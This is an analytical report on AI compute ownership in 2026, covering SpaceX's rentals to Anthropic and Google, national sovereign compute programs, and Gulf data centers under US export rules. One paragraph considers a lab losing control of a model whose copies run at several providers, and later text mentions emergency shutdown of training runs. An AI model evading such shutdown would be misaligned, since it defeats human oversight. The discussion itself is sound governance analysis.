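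In June, Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, which it called "bridge capacity" to meet demand from business customers (The Straits Times, 2026, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*). Google also owns around 5% of SpaceX. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays SpaceX $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

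The price of Google's deal shows how scarce working data centers had become. If the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying around $4.50 an hour for each H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 on long contracts signed in 2025. At that rate, Google will pay about $39,000 per H100e in a year, roughly twice the cost of buying the chips from Nvidia. The rent also covers the building, electricity and other equipment, but much of the premium is presumably for getting the capacity immediately.

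The rentals changed who uses the chips but not who owns them, so SpaceX now resembles a neocloud that also develops its own models. In mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites, and Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI and any other tenants. Google's contract covers another 280,000, although SpaceX is still adding chips at Colossus 2.

### Labs with their own hardware

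Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are moving towards hardware that no cloud company controls. Anthropic has ordered Google's TPUs through Broadcom, but it may not be their legal owner. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a separate company set up for the purpose bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. This company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders and Broadcom would have a stronger interest in the chips than Google, which designed them.

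According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic has also signed a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, which will deliver the space in 2027 and 2028. Under such leases, the landlord usually provides the building and power, and the tenant supplies the chips. If that is true here, Anthropic would have far more control over the site than it has at Colossus, though TeraWulf could still cut off the electricity.

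OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, at least five times its 2025 level. Its plans include the chip it designed with Broadcom, purchases of TPUs and the Ohio campus that Nvidia's guarantee supports. These plans don't show how much of the hardware OpenAI will own. It may use the same kind of financing company as Anthropic, in which case statistics would list an investment fund or a lender's subsidiary as the owner.

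### What a lab can do with rented chips

A lab that rents a whole cluster decides what runs on it. It can stop serving some users to train a new model, or pause training to handle a surge in demand. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users. It can't reallocate the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models, because Microsoft controls those chips.

A company that rents compute can't sell the chips, borrow against them or keep them after the contract ends, and the contract may end early. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026) reports that Google's contract has the same notice period and that Google can leave from 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has called Anthropic's rental short-term and said he might take the capacity back, according to 虎嗅网's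 *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026).

Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other. 虎嗅网 also reports that xAI spent months training a coding model on the output of Anthropic's Claude, and that xAI's engineers found ways to keep using Claude after Anthropic cut off their access. SpaceX could stop renting to Anthropic, but it would lose $15 billion a year unless it found another customer, which might not be hard during a shortage.

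Using many providers makes it harder for any one of them to cripple a lab. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium campuses in Indiana and probably Mississippi supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, or around half of its compute. Since then, Anthropic has added SpaceX and CoreWeave as providers and expanded its contracts with Google and Amazon. If its compute quadruples in 2026, Colossus 1 will provide only about 6% of the total. Forkast, a news site, argues that no single landlord, cloud company or chip supplier now controls Anthropic's access to compute.

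That is probably true of a complete cutoff, but losing a large provider could still do serious damage. Software written for Trainium or TPUs needs changes before it runs well on Nvidia's GPUs. A training run that needs one large campus can't simply continue on spare chips at ten others, and in a shortage there may be few spare chips anyway. Nvidia, Google and Broadcom also decide who gets the next generation of hardware, no matter how many providers a lab rents from.

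Spreading contracts gives much less protection against the American government, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and their main providers.

Several providers would also be slower to act than one in an emergency. If a lab lost control of a model, Amazon could stop the copies running on its chips, but copies at Google or SpaceX would keep running until those companies acted too. The lab could normally shut down every copy itself. If it was unwilling or unable, someone else would need an up-to-date list of all its providers, including the landlords and financing companies behind the hardware it treats as its own.

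## National programs for sovereign compute

Governments outside the United States and China are also buying AI chips, subsidizing them or promising to rent them. The main programs in the EU, Britain, France, India and Japan account for roughly 90,000 H100e of running capacity, about 0.2% of the world total in mid-2026. Governments have announced far larger projects, but private companies would own most of that capacity, and American companies would design nearly all of the chips.

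### What governments want from their own compute

One aim of national compute programs is to keep access to AI in a crisis. In June 2026 the US government banned foreign use of Anthropic's best models, according to Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026). Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that an export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off two models for users worldwide, which appears to be the same event. Domestic chips would have solved only part of the problem, because a country that loses an American model still needs another one to run, such as one with published weights.

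Governments also want sensitive data and public services to stay under their own law, although a data center can sometimes be subject to foreign law through the company that runs it. They hope to gain jobs, tax revenue and domestic technology companies. Deloitte adds that models built at home may better reflect a country's language and customs.

Research is the best-established use. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects by January 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). A node is a single server, often with four GPUs. The average project received enough time to run 85 nodes continuously for a month. That is a generous allocation for a university group, but very little compute by a frontier lab's standards.

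These aims can conflict. A ministry that mainly wants jobs and fast adoption might welcome an Amazon data center, while one that wants legal control might keep Amazon out. CSET argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty.

### Three tests of compute sovereignty

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask three things about a country: how much AI compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. They use data on nine leading cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, that together have about 70% of the global market.

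The nine companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centers). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of them had AI accelerators. The table shows how many countries pass each test.

| Test | What the country needs | Countries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A cloud region with AI chips inside its borders | 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training |
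| Operator | A domestic company running such a region | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Supplier | A domestic company designing the chips | The United States and China |

The supplier result comes from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the same research. The summary also reports that American companies designed the chips in over 95% of cases.

EU countries host 27 of the 132 regions, one more than the United States. But European companies run only six regions worldwide, compared with 87 for American companies and 39 for Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Non-European companies must therefore run at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions.

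The study counts regions without accounting for their size, so it is weak evidence about shares of computing power. The United States has only a fifth of the regions but 72% of the compute added since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs data. The study also omits public supercomputers, neoclouds and small local providers, so a country can fail the operator test and still have a capable domestic company.

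The investment figures from Richardson and colleagues partly account for differences in size. Of the investment in projects outside the United States with a reported AI purpose, 56% went to projects operated by American companies and 19% to projects operated by domestic companies. The remaining 25% went to projects with no identifiable operator. Even if all of those operators were domestic, the domestic share would be 44%, still below the American share.

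### Europe's supercomputers and AI factories

The EU has the largest public program in this group. According to its January figures, EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs in operation and 27,104 Nvidia GH200s due soon in three new machines: JUPITER in Germany, DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. All three were on the June 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Two new EuroHPC systems join TOP500* (2026).

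A GH200 has about the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100. Most of the other chips are older Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs, which have about a third and a fifth of that speed, respectively. The 57,428 GPUs therefore amount to roughly 40,000 H100e. That total excludes Alice Recoque, a new French supercomputer that EuroHPC also counts among its machines. EuroHPC budgeted €1.23 billion to acquire its systems, including those without GPUs. Google spent that much on capital projects in less than three days in the third quarter of 2026.

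EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which add AI-optimized computers, data and technical help for small companies to its supercomputing centers. The largest should eventually have about 25,000 advanced processors each. HammerHAI, one of the first new systems in the program, was due to start operating in the second half of 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

### Gigafactories before anyone builds them

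The EU's plan for much larger "gigafactories" has shrunk at each step from expressions of interest to funding. In 2025, companies that expressed interest expected to buy at least three million GPUs, BeBeez reported. The formal call for tenders in July 2026 provides for four sites with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all 600,000 were Nvidia B300s, they would amount to 1.5 million H100e.

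*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) instead gives a minimum of 100,000 chips for every site. Open Future's split fits the official rule better. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factories have. Those have 25,000, so the requirement is 75,000 to 100,000.

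The headline budget is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. The only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Together, the two contributions would make up 7% of the headline budget. Most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

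The European Commission estimates that each AI gigafactory will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimated prices for B300s, 100,000 chips would cost $3.8 billion to $4.9 billion. The chips for a large site could therefore use up most of that sum before the consortium paid for land, buildings or power.

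No bids had arrived by late October 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, so the deadline was moved to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On November 5, EuroHPC extended the deadline for one of the call's two parts again, to February 4, 2027, because member states needed more time to approve their contributions. The lack of early bids is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit close to a deadline. The budget delays are more concerning, because the business case depends on governments as customers.

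EuroHPC expects the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection, so the first sites could open in the second half of 2028. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year from its July 2026 level, it will reach about 275 million H100e by mid-2028. The seven sites would then hold 0.5% of that total if they used B300s, or 1.6% if they used chips three times as fast.

### Programs in other countries

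Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had 5,448 GH200s when it opened fully in July 2025. Dawn, a machine in Cambridge, had about 1,000 Intel GPUs at the time. Together they come to about 6,000 H100e. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030 and announced about £1 billion to fund the expansion.

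In Britain's AI growth zones, the government helps private developers get planning permission and grid connections, so a zone adds chips only if a company decides to buy them. The government looked for sites that could reach at least 500 megawatts. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced in 2025 that their Stargate UK project would include a site in the North East growth zone, but OpenAI has since scaled back its Stargate plans in Europe.

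France also relies mainly on private money. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, much of it from foreign investors. Deloitte describes an €8.5 billion data center project planned for 2028, whose backers include Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and the Emirati investment firm MGX. France's national research supercomputer, Jean Zay, is far smaller. Its latest large expansion added 1,456 H100s.

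India's government subsidizes access to privately owned chips. Through its IndiaAI Mission, researchers and startups rent them at reduced prices from several approved providers. *On Sovereign Compute*, a post on the vendor blog ornncompute, puts the total at over 38,000 GPUs. The mission's budget, which also covers training and other programs, is about $1.2 billion. The chips come from several companies and generations, so counting each as one H100e is a rough approximation.

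Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200s. A proposed $65 billion government package through 2030 covers semiconductors as well as AI, including support for the new chipmaker Rapidus, so it isn't a budget for buying accelerators.

South Korea has the largest single announcement. In October 2025 Nvidia said that the government and four Korean companies would deploy over 260,000 of its GPUs. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000, and the internet company Naver would get about 60,000. If all were B200s or B300s, they would amount to 650,000 H100e. The government's first purchase was about 13,000 chips. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still listed South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known operational AI data center, so most of the GPUs had probably not been deployed yet.

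Canada has allocated C$2 billion to sovereign compute: C$1 billion for public infrastructure, C$700 million to attract private data center investment, and C$300 million to help companies and researchers pay for compute. It has not published a number of chips.

The table separates capacity that users can already access from capacity that has only been ordered, funded or planned. Most of the British, French, Indian and Japanese figures are from 2025, so the current totals may be somewhat higher.

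| Program | Running (H100e) | Ordered | Public money | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | 40,000 | Further AI systems, such as HammerHAI | €1.23 billion for supercomputers | 19 AI factories |
| EU gigafactories | 0 | 0 | About €1 billion firm from the EU | 1.5 million H100e |
| Britain | 6,000 | n/a | About £1 billion | About 120,000 H100e by 2030; growth zones of 500 MW or more |
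| France | 1,500 | n/a | n/a | €109 billion of mostly private investment |
| India | 38,000 (privately owned) | n/a | About $1.2 billion for the whole mission | n/a |
| Japan | 6,000 | n/a | n/a | $65 billion, including chipmaking |
| South Korea | No public total | 13,000 government chips, up to 32,000 H100e | n/a | Up to 650,000 H100e |
| Canada | No public total | n/a | C$2 billion | n/a |

The running capacity totals about 91,500 H100e, which is 0.2% of the 44 million H100e in the world in July 2026 and 6% of the 1,475,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus. If South Korea's first 13,000 chips were all running, the total would be about 8% of Colossus 2.

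Private data centers don't close Europe's compute gap. The Carnegie Endowment found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic.

### Who would own and run a gigafactory

Industry-led consortia would build and operate the gigafactories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Public bodies can join a consortium, but the EU and member states would contribute mainly by promising to buy computing time as "anchor customers". Their guaranteed payments would help the consortium raise private money, much as contracts with Microsoft or Meta help neoclouds.

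American companies would probably supply the chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). Converge Digest notes that nearly every major AI factory announced in Europe also uses Nvidia's networking and software, which makes it harder to switch suppliers.

According to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026), the companies preparing the bid are Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the Estonian energy storage company Skeleton, and two companies that rent out AI chips, Verda of Finland and Nscale of Britain. If the bid wins, Nscale, which already rents chips to Microsoft in Norway, could help run a site meant to make the EU more independent.

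The EU will not choose winners until 2027, so nobody yet knows how much gigafactory capacity neoclouds will own. Under the ownership rules, governments could use the computing hours they had bought, but they would have much less say over the rest of the site than they have at public supercomputers such as EuroHPC's, where EuroHPC decides which projects get time.

South Korea's agreement gives the state a similar minority role. The government would get at most 19% of the 260,000 chips, and it chose Naver, Kakao and NHN Cloud to run them. Korean companies would own most of the rest. The program therefore passes the operator test but fails the supplier test.

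### Sovereign capacity from American companies

American cloud companies also offer to set aside part of their infrastructure for governments as a "sovereign cloud". The Republic of Agora (2025) describes several versions, from private clouds inside government buildings to regions cut off from the provider's other data centers. Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud, more than six times EuroHPC's budget for supercomputers, though much of Amazon's spending will pay for ordinary cloud computing. The company says EU citizens will run and secure the service, which is based in Germany.

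An arrangement like this can keep data in Europe and limit what Amazon's American staff can see, but it doesn't create an independent owner of AI chips, because Amazon still owns the company that runs the service. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies. Tech Policy Press's *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls the business "sovereignty as a service" and argues that the sellers shape what governments think sovereignty means.

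Domestic and American capacity also grow side by side. Amazon and SK plan to build what they describe as South Korea's largest AI data center by 2029, for about $5 billion. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers in the country alongside the Korean companies KT and NHN. The Canadian government awarded up to C$240 million to the Canadian AI developer Cohere, which planned to spend the money on capacity at a domestic data center run by the American neocloud CoreWeave.

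### Nvidia's sovereign revenue

Nvidia's sales are a check on the size of all these programs. In August 2025 the company forecast $20 billion of revenue from sovereign customers in that financial year, twice as much as the year before. Its data center revenue for the four quarters to January 2026 was $193.7 billion, so the forecast was about 10% of the total. If sovereign sales were 50% above the forecast, they would still be only about 15%.

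Growth in sovereign sales has not clearly raised that share. Nvidia said in its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that sovereign revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Total data center revenue rose 92%. Nvidia gave no dollar figure for sovereign sales, so their share for that quarter can't be calculated.

Nvidia also did not define "sovereign customer". The term could cover a ministry, a state-owned oil company with a data center, or a private telecom company that rents chips to its government. Nvidia says its AI infrastructure is in nearly 40 countries, but that count includes ordinary commercial sites.

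The $20 billion forecast is far too large to be mainly for public supercomputers. Spending 80% of it on chips, at $15,000 to $20,000 per H100e, would have bought about 0.8 million to 1.1 million H100e in one year, around ten times the running capacity in the table. Some of those chips had probably not been installed yet, and some went to countries the table leaves out, including the Gulf states. But most of the buyers were probably companies, as Epoch AI's ownership research also suggests.

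Deloitte predicts that governments and companies will commit over $100 billion to sovereign compute in 2026, and that companies from outside the United States and China will increase their share of the world's AI compute from 10% to about 20% by 2030. The 10% figure is doubtful because Deloitte takes it from press coverage of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's study, which counted cloud regions rather than chips. Recent growth is also evidence against the predicted increase, since 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

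### Whether small programs can matter

Critics of sovereign compute can point to its small scale. The EU's gigafactories, South Korea's agreement and Britain's expansion add up to about 2.3 million H100e. If all of this were running in mid-2028, it would make up about 0.8% of the world total at the growth rate used above and lower the five hyperscalers' share by about half a percentage point.

The programs also depend on the same few suppliers as everyone else. Brookings (2026) finds chokepoints at every layer of the industry, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and concludes that countries should aim for "managed interdependence". A government would identify which foreign companies it relies on at each layer, find second suppliers where it can, and insist on technical standards that let it move its software and data to other suppliers. Following this advice would cost much less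 than building gigafactories, and would help even a country with no large data center.

Supporters of public compute reply that a country doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to benefit from having some. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a small amount of pooled capacity that would make a government's rules credible and its dependence reversible. For example, a regulator's threat to exclude a foreign AI company is more convincing if hospitals and ministries have somewhere else to run their software.

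This argument is strongest for public services and research. If EuroHPC's 27,104 GH200s were all in one place and ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, released in 2023. The chips are spread over three countries and are busy with climate models and other science, but they could still run existing open models for essential services or let independent researchers test AI systems. Operators of public machines also allocate time by application rather than price, so a university doesn't have to bid against Anthropic during a shortage.

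The case for bargaining power is weaker. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends that Australia invest in compute, critical minerals and AI testing so that Washington has more to lose by cutting it off. But the paper concludes that none of these assets gives Australia enough leverage yet.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, interviewed by Walker (2026) in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, argues that hosting training gives a country more leverage than hosting inference. One likely reason is that a developer can fairly easily serve users from another country, but needs a whole other campus to move a large training run. A host country may therefore gain more leverage from a foreign lab's training campus than from a publicly owned machine that no lab needs, although the lab could still choose a different country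 for its next campus.

The chips in public supercomputers are among the easiest to track and govern, because their locations are known and their operators record which projects received time. Gigafactories would be harder to govern, since private consortia would run them for many customers in at least seven countries. Before the sites open, the EU could use its purchase contracts to require records of large training runs, or a way to shut down a run in an emergency. It would have more influence over those terms if governments had already committed the €10 billion.

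## Data centers in the Gulf states

The Gulf's planned AI campuses are much larger than Europe's gigafactories, and construction is further along. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the first two buildings of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi were complete. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, plans more than six gigawatts. American companies will supply most of the chips and run many of them, so the projects could move compute to new countries without putting much of it under new owners. The Gulf probably still held well under 1% of the world's AI compute in late 2026.

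### Why the Gulf builds

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want industries that will outlast oil. Both countries market themselves as reliable sources of the land and abundant energy that AI developers want, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Their state funds can pay for a campus before it has customers, which is hard for a neocloud that borrows against customer contracts. The government is often both investor and regulator, so a project it favors usually gets permits quickly.

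The first Abu Dhabi buildings took about 19 months from announcement to completion. That is quick but not exceptional, since large sites elsewhere also open in under two years.

Energy may also be scarcer than advertised. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Saudi Arabia has plenty of fuel but needs more substations and power lines to supply its sites.

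Diplomacy matters as well. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Gulf governments also rely on American military protection, and a campus full of American equipment may give Washington another reason to provide it.

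### From export licenses to agreements between governments

In October 2023 the United States began requiring a license to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf, partly because officials feared the chips would end up in China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have also limited how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

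Two days later, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus and a technology agreement between their governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the administration has since dropped its plan to write a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Gulf states therefore negotiate their access to chips one country at a time.

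The first large approvals took another six months. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed Humain and G42, the Emirati AI company leading the Abu Dhabi project, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is about 87,500 H100e per company.

A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 went much further for the UAE. Advanced AI chips going there still generally need a license, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists recipients that no longer need one: Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support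 for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

The exemption has no limit on the number of chips, so the volumes Commerce approved in 2025 are no longer a ceiling for these recipients. The exemption doesn't cover other Emirati state-owned companies or government contractors. Anthropic and the American neoclouds are not on the list either, though they can apply. The commerce secretary must decide each application within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

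G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or get a new authorization. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means. If reincorporating in the United States is enough, the two companies' chips could be counted as American instead of Emirati in statistics by owner nationality, without any change in who controls the companies.

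Saudi Arabia has no equivalent exemption. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states.

### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that Reuters puts at $30 billion. Its partners are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing the cluster, and G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

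OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) later reported a third-quarter target, which the project missed by a few months. The completed buildings can support 200 megawatts, but this capacity doesn't show how many chips are installed or running.

Control over the site is divided. G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

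It is less clear who will own the chips. G42 has approval to buy its own, and OpenAI and Oracle can now bring in theirs without a license. The 35,000 chips approved in November would need about 73 megawatts, or 37% of the first phase, if each draws roughly 2,090 watts, the figure for a GB200. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. If Commerce was counting modules, the approval would cover about 73% of the first phase. Either way, filling the buildings requires more chips than the approval covers.

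OpenAI is the main intended user, but the UAE expects to benefit too. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. A G42 executive said in 2025 that the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the campus's other four gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

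The US and UAE governments have published only some of the conditions for these arrangements. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The White House said at the time that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Press reports later described this as dollar-for-dollar matching.

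| Condition | Terms | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Emirati agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies need no license | Published |
| Expiry for G42 and Core42 | April 6, 2027, unless they become American or get a new authorization | Published, but "American" is undefined |
| Security and reporting | "Rigorous" requirements attached to the November 2025 approvals | Existence published, details not |
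| Share for American operators | 80% of up to 500,000 chips a year | Reported only |
| Investment in the United States | American data centers at least as large as the Emirati ones | Published in general terms; dollar-for-dollar matching reported only |
| Relations with China | The UAE ends its AI ties | Reported only |

The 80% share may be the most important of these terms for ownership, but it does not appear in the July 2026 rule. Until April 2027, that rule lets G42 import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. If the reported split still applies, the two governments must be enforcing it through an agreement they haven't published.

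Some of the unpublished security rules have been put into practice. Morgan Lewis reports that certain Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion (the transfer of chips to someone who isn't allowed to have them). Outsiders can't judge how strict those systems are.

### Microsoft's chips in the UAE

Microsoft had advanced chips in the UAE well before Stargate. In 2024 it said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). The two companies negotiated the deal with their governments' support, and it included security commitments.

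Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (roughly 7,000 H100e) in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s (roughly 20,000 H100e), which Microsoft planned to ship as GB300s. Microsoft said it was using the chips to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

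These chips are the clearest case of American control in the Gulf because Microsoft owns and operates them. Microsoft and G42 also announced a 200-megawatt expansion through Khazna, which they expected to start opening before the end of 2026. If GB200s filled it, the expansion would hold the equivalent of about 240,000 H100s, nine times what the earlier licenses covered.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

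Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and the state oil company Aramco also has a large stake. In November 2025, Humain announced that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, hours before the US Commerce Department approved 35,000 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The approval covered about 6% of the planned purchase.

Humain's next order is much closer to what it is allowed to import. In October 2026 it announced a program with Nvidia for around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts. The full 84 megawatts would be about 3,100 watts per GPU, compared with 2,090 for a GB200, so Humain may be planning to use a newer generation or leaving room to expand. Hancock reports that work is due to begin in the fourth quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027.

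Foreign customers will use much of this capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American company has reserved 50 of the 84 megawatts. xAI has announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius will be the first customer of Humain's planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast. Humain is therefore becoming as much a neocloud or a company that rents out data centers as a national AI lab, though the state backing it can wait longer for a profit than private investors can.

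Humain's AMD systems were running by August 2026. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that MI355X chips were serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", without giving a number. AMD, Cisco and Humain said in 2025 that they would start with 100 megawatts and aim for up to one gigawatt by 2030.

Funding so far is much smaller than the plans require. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $180 billion. In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that $293 million of this is for GPUs that need about 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for grid connections that could serve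 up to a gigawatt. At Epoch AI's prices, 25 megawatts of B300s would cost roughly $450 million to $590 million, so the $293 million would pay for half to two-thirds of them. Humain was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

### Qatar, Kuwait and the regional picture

Qatar and Kuwait have announced smaller or less specific plans. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would open a cloud region in Kuwait with AI services. Neither announcement included a chip count that would allow a comparison with Abu Dhabi.

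| Project | Planned size | Chips approved | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, starting with 200 MW | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no limit for listed companies since July 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW complete; chip count not public |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | No limit for listed companies | Under revision |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 200 MW expansion | 81,900 A100 equivalents by September 2025; no limit since July 2026 | At least 21,500 A100 equivalents delivered |
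| Humain with Nvidia | 27,000 GPUs and 84 MW; 600,000 chips in the longer term | Up to 35,000 GB300s | First phase due to begin in the fourth quarter |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW | No public total | Some systems running |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | No public total | Announced |

### The dispute over exporting the chips

Supporters of the exports want the Gulf to build on American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November approvals as central to the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals. Supporters often argue that Gulf states would turn to Chinese suppliers if Washington refused. Chinese suppliers could not yet replace Nvidia on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026,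 and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

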